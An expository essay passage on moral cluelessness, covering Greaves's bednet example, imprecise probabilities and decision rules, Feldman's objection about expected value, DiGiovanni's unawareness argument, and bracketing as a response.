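Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness, because every unforeseeable effect has an equally plausible opposite. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to think that one act's indirect effects tend to be much better than another's, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

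Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, charity evaluators consistently ranked it among the best in the world, mainly because the nets prevent young children from dying. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and may have children too. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other families have, in ways that are hard to estimate. If the population grows as a result, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad, and the total effect on other people may be far larger than the benefit to the child.

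Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that when foreigners pay for health services, governments may provide less and citizens may demand less of them.

The symmetry argument doesn't apply to whether the world is overpopulated or underpopulated, because the cases for the two views rely on different evidence. And no sensible principle assigns a claim a probability of 50% whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

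To see what is at stake, suppose that preventing a death is worth 1 to the child, and that the resulting change in population is worth +10 or −10 to everyone else. If p is the probability that the change is good, the expected value is

1 + 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 9

This is zero when p is 0.45. At 0.4 the nets do harm on average (−1), and at 0.6 they do three times as much good as the direct benefit alone. An evaluator who counted only the prevented deaths could measure them perfectly and still be wrong about whether the nets do good or harm on average.

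*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Even her simple case of helping an old lady may be partly complex. The help might make bystanders slightly kinder, or it might encourage the old lady to take more walks on dangerous roads, and these possibilities aren't symmetric. Whether they matter depends on whether such influences persist or fade like the effect of the first coin.

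### Probabilities that are not single numbers

Imprecise probabilities are one way to describe complex cluelessness. A person has a set of probability assignments that all seem reasonable on the evidence, rather than a single probability for each outcome. If p could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of the nets ranges from −3 to +5. Buying nets is better than doing nothing under some of these assignments and worse under others, so neither is better overall.

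The two options are unranked, which is different from being tied. If they were tied, a small bonus to one would make it better. But a bonus of 0.1 would change the range for the nets to −2.9 to +5.1, and the options would still be unranked.

Two options can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. Suppose a second charity prevents the same deaths and also gives each child a treatment worth 0.1. The second charity is better by 0.1 on every assignment, because the doubt about population affects both charities equally. So people can often compare two similar programs even when they can't say whether either does more good than harm.

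Greaves considers three rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities:

| Rule | When an act is permissible | Verdict on the nets |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No alternative is better on every assignment | Buying them and doing nothing are both permissible |
| Restrictive | No alternative is better on any assignment | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluational | It is best on every assignment; if it is best on only some, there is no definite answer | No definite answer for either |

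She finds the third rule the most promising because it best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. Under the first two rules, both options have the same status, so a person could simply pick one, as people do when two options are equally good.

But Greaves is not sure that the discomfort is rational. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these decisions without feeling paralyzed. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) describes the problem without imprecise probabilities, partly because some people find the motivation for them hard to grasp.

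An orthodox Bayesian would say that a rational person settles on one probability and acts on it. An overseer who has to give a single number as a reward must do the same. But two equally careful overseers could settle on 0.4 and 0.6, and then reward opposite choices. The average of their verdicts would depend on who was on the panel.

### Is expected value harder to know than actual value?

Feldman's objection that expected value is even harder to find than actual value also applies to the distant future. He calls it daunting to trace each act's actual consequences until the end of time, and "double-daunting" to trace all its *possible* consequences that far and work out their probabilities.

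He also argues that many of the necessary numbers don't exist. He imagines asking Jill about an outcome in which her patient takes an aspirin, loses the bottle, switches to another painkiller and feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill has never thought about this outcome and has no opinion on how likely it is.

Defenders of expected value often say rough estimates are good enough. Feldman replies that someone who cares about actual value can make rough guesses too, so expected value has no practical advantage. A trusted sage could tell people which act will actually be best, just as one could tell them which has the highest expected value.

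Guessing an action's expected value is more useful, however, than guessing its outcome. If Jill guesses which drug will actually do best, she has to choose one of the two that might kill John. A rough estimate of expected value would lead her to the safe drug, even if her numbers were somewhat off.

Greaves answers Feldman's main argument by pointing out that people can know which act has the higher expected value without knowing the expected value of each. They need only the difference, and anything equally likely either way cancels out. Jill can ignore the child as bad as Hitler for the same reason that the helper can ignore the 22nd-century dictator. This reply is convincing for simple cluelessness. In complex cases nobody can estimate the difference, so Feldman's objection keeps much of its force.

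Elizabeth Harman, commenting on Feldman's paper, suggested another reply, that people might be good at sensing which option has the highest expected value without calculating it. Feldman thinks this would take the powers of a mathematical savant. Experience can replace much of the calculation, though. A pinball player learns roughly what a shot at the bumpers is worth by taking many such shots, without listing the ball's possible paths. But nobody has comparable experience of how their acts affect people a thousand years later.

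Feldman himself accepts that calculating makes sense in some cases, such as a medical decision with a few alternatives and published success rates. In others, he recommends asking an expert, following conventional morality or, if the stakes are small, tossing a coin.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Jill could at least consider Feldman's imaginary outcome once he had described it. Recent work concerns unawareness, where people can't describe some possible outcomes at all. The engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 could not have assigned a probability to the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, because chemists didn't work out how that could happen until the 1970s.

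DiGiovanni (2025), in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, applies this to people who want to do good impartially, giving weight to all consequences, however distant. He asks whether their projects might be neither good, bad nor neutral in expectation. In *Cluelessness*, his 2026 summary of the argument, he concludes that the expected values of these people's options are too imprecise to compare, whether they use formal models or rules of thumb. They would therefore have no consequence-based justification for preferring any act to another.

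This is a much stronger conclusion than Greaves's. It requires only that nobody has good grounds to assume the unknown effects cancel, and that an act might change them systematically. They don't have to be bad overall. A plan to reduce the risk of human extinction, for example, affects which institutions and technologies survive, and there are no obvious opposite effects to cancel these out. DiGiovanni stresses that his argument doesn't imply that nothing people do matters.

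Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered $7,000 in prizes for essays and comments on the argument, and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry, such as an original solution. The EA Forum hosted a discussion of the selected entries in August, during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026).

*The Train to Arbitraryland* points out that no clear line separates understanding a decision well enough to trust a best guess from understanding it so poorly that one must suspend judgment. DiGiovanni accepts some version of this problem but puts impartial altruism on the side where one must suspend judgment. The paper replies that a person could be justified in choosing in at least some contrived situations. An unclear boundary doesn't show that every case is unclear, so both views still have to explain why a particular decision falls where it does.

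On DiGiovanni's account, justifying a choice between acts requires reason to expect that an ideal agent, able to add up all the consequences, would judge one act better. Another entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, notes that people might reach this conclusion without adding up anything themselves. They could rely on Feldman's trusted sage or on a rule of thumb with a long record of success, although no rule has a record of predicting effects over thousands of years.

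A more modest objection is that some rules of thumb must be at least slightly better than chance. With M at 10,000, a rule that is right 50.1% of the time would have an expected value of 20. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, replies that claims of the form "slightly better in expectation" don't make sense here. If the reasonable probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.7, the evidence gives no reason to prefer 0.501 to 0.499. His critics can answer that he needs to defend that range, because one that didn't extend to both sides of 0.5 would settle the matter.

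### Setting aside what nobody can judge

If some effects are impossible to judge, people could leave them out and decide based on the rest, an approach called bracketing. In the bednet example, the benefit to the child is clear but the effect on everyone else isn't, so someone using bracketing would set aside the effect on everyone else and choose the nets. Unlike the symmetry argument, bracketing doesn't include the claim that the omitted effects average zero.

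The recommendation can depend on how people divide up the effects. Suppose a project changes the welfare of three towns by 1 − u, u and −1 − u, and all anyone knows about u is that it lies between −100 and 100. The total is −u, so the project might be very good or very bad. If we set aside the third town, the other two together gain exactly 1 whatever u is, which favors the project. If we set aside the first town instead, the other two together lose exactly 1, which counts against it.

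DiGiovanni makes this kind of objection in the same sequence, saying that bracketing gives little guidance unless some way of dividing up the effects is better than the others. Dividing them by person seems natural to someone who cares about individuals, but effects could also be grouped by time or by cause. More research might also clarify a group that looks impossible to judge, and leaving that group out removes the incentive to do the research.

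In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni applies bracketing to moral views instead of effects. If impartial concern for all consequences can't rank two acts, a person who also gives some weight to other moral views, such as duties to people nearby, can set that concern aside and choose based on those other views. Most people hold such views, and would save a drowning child in front of them. But someone who cares only about the total of all consequences can't do this, because they have no other moral view to use.
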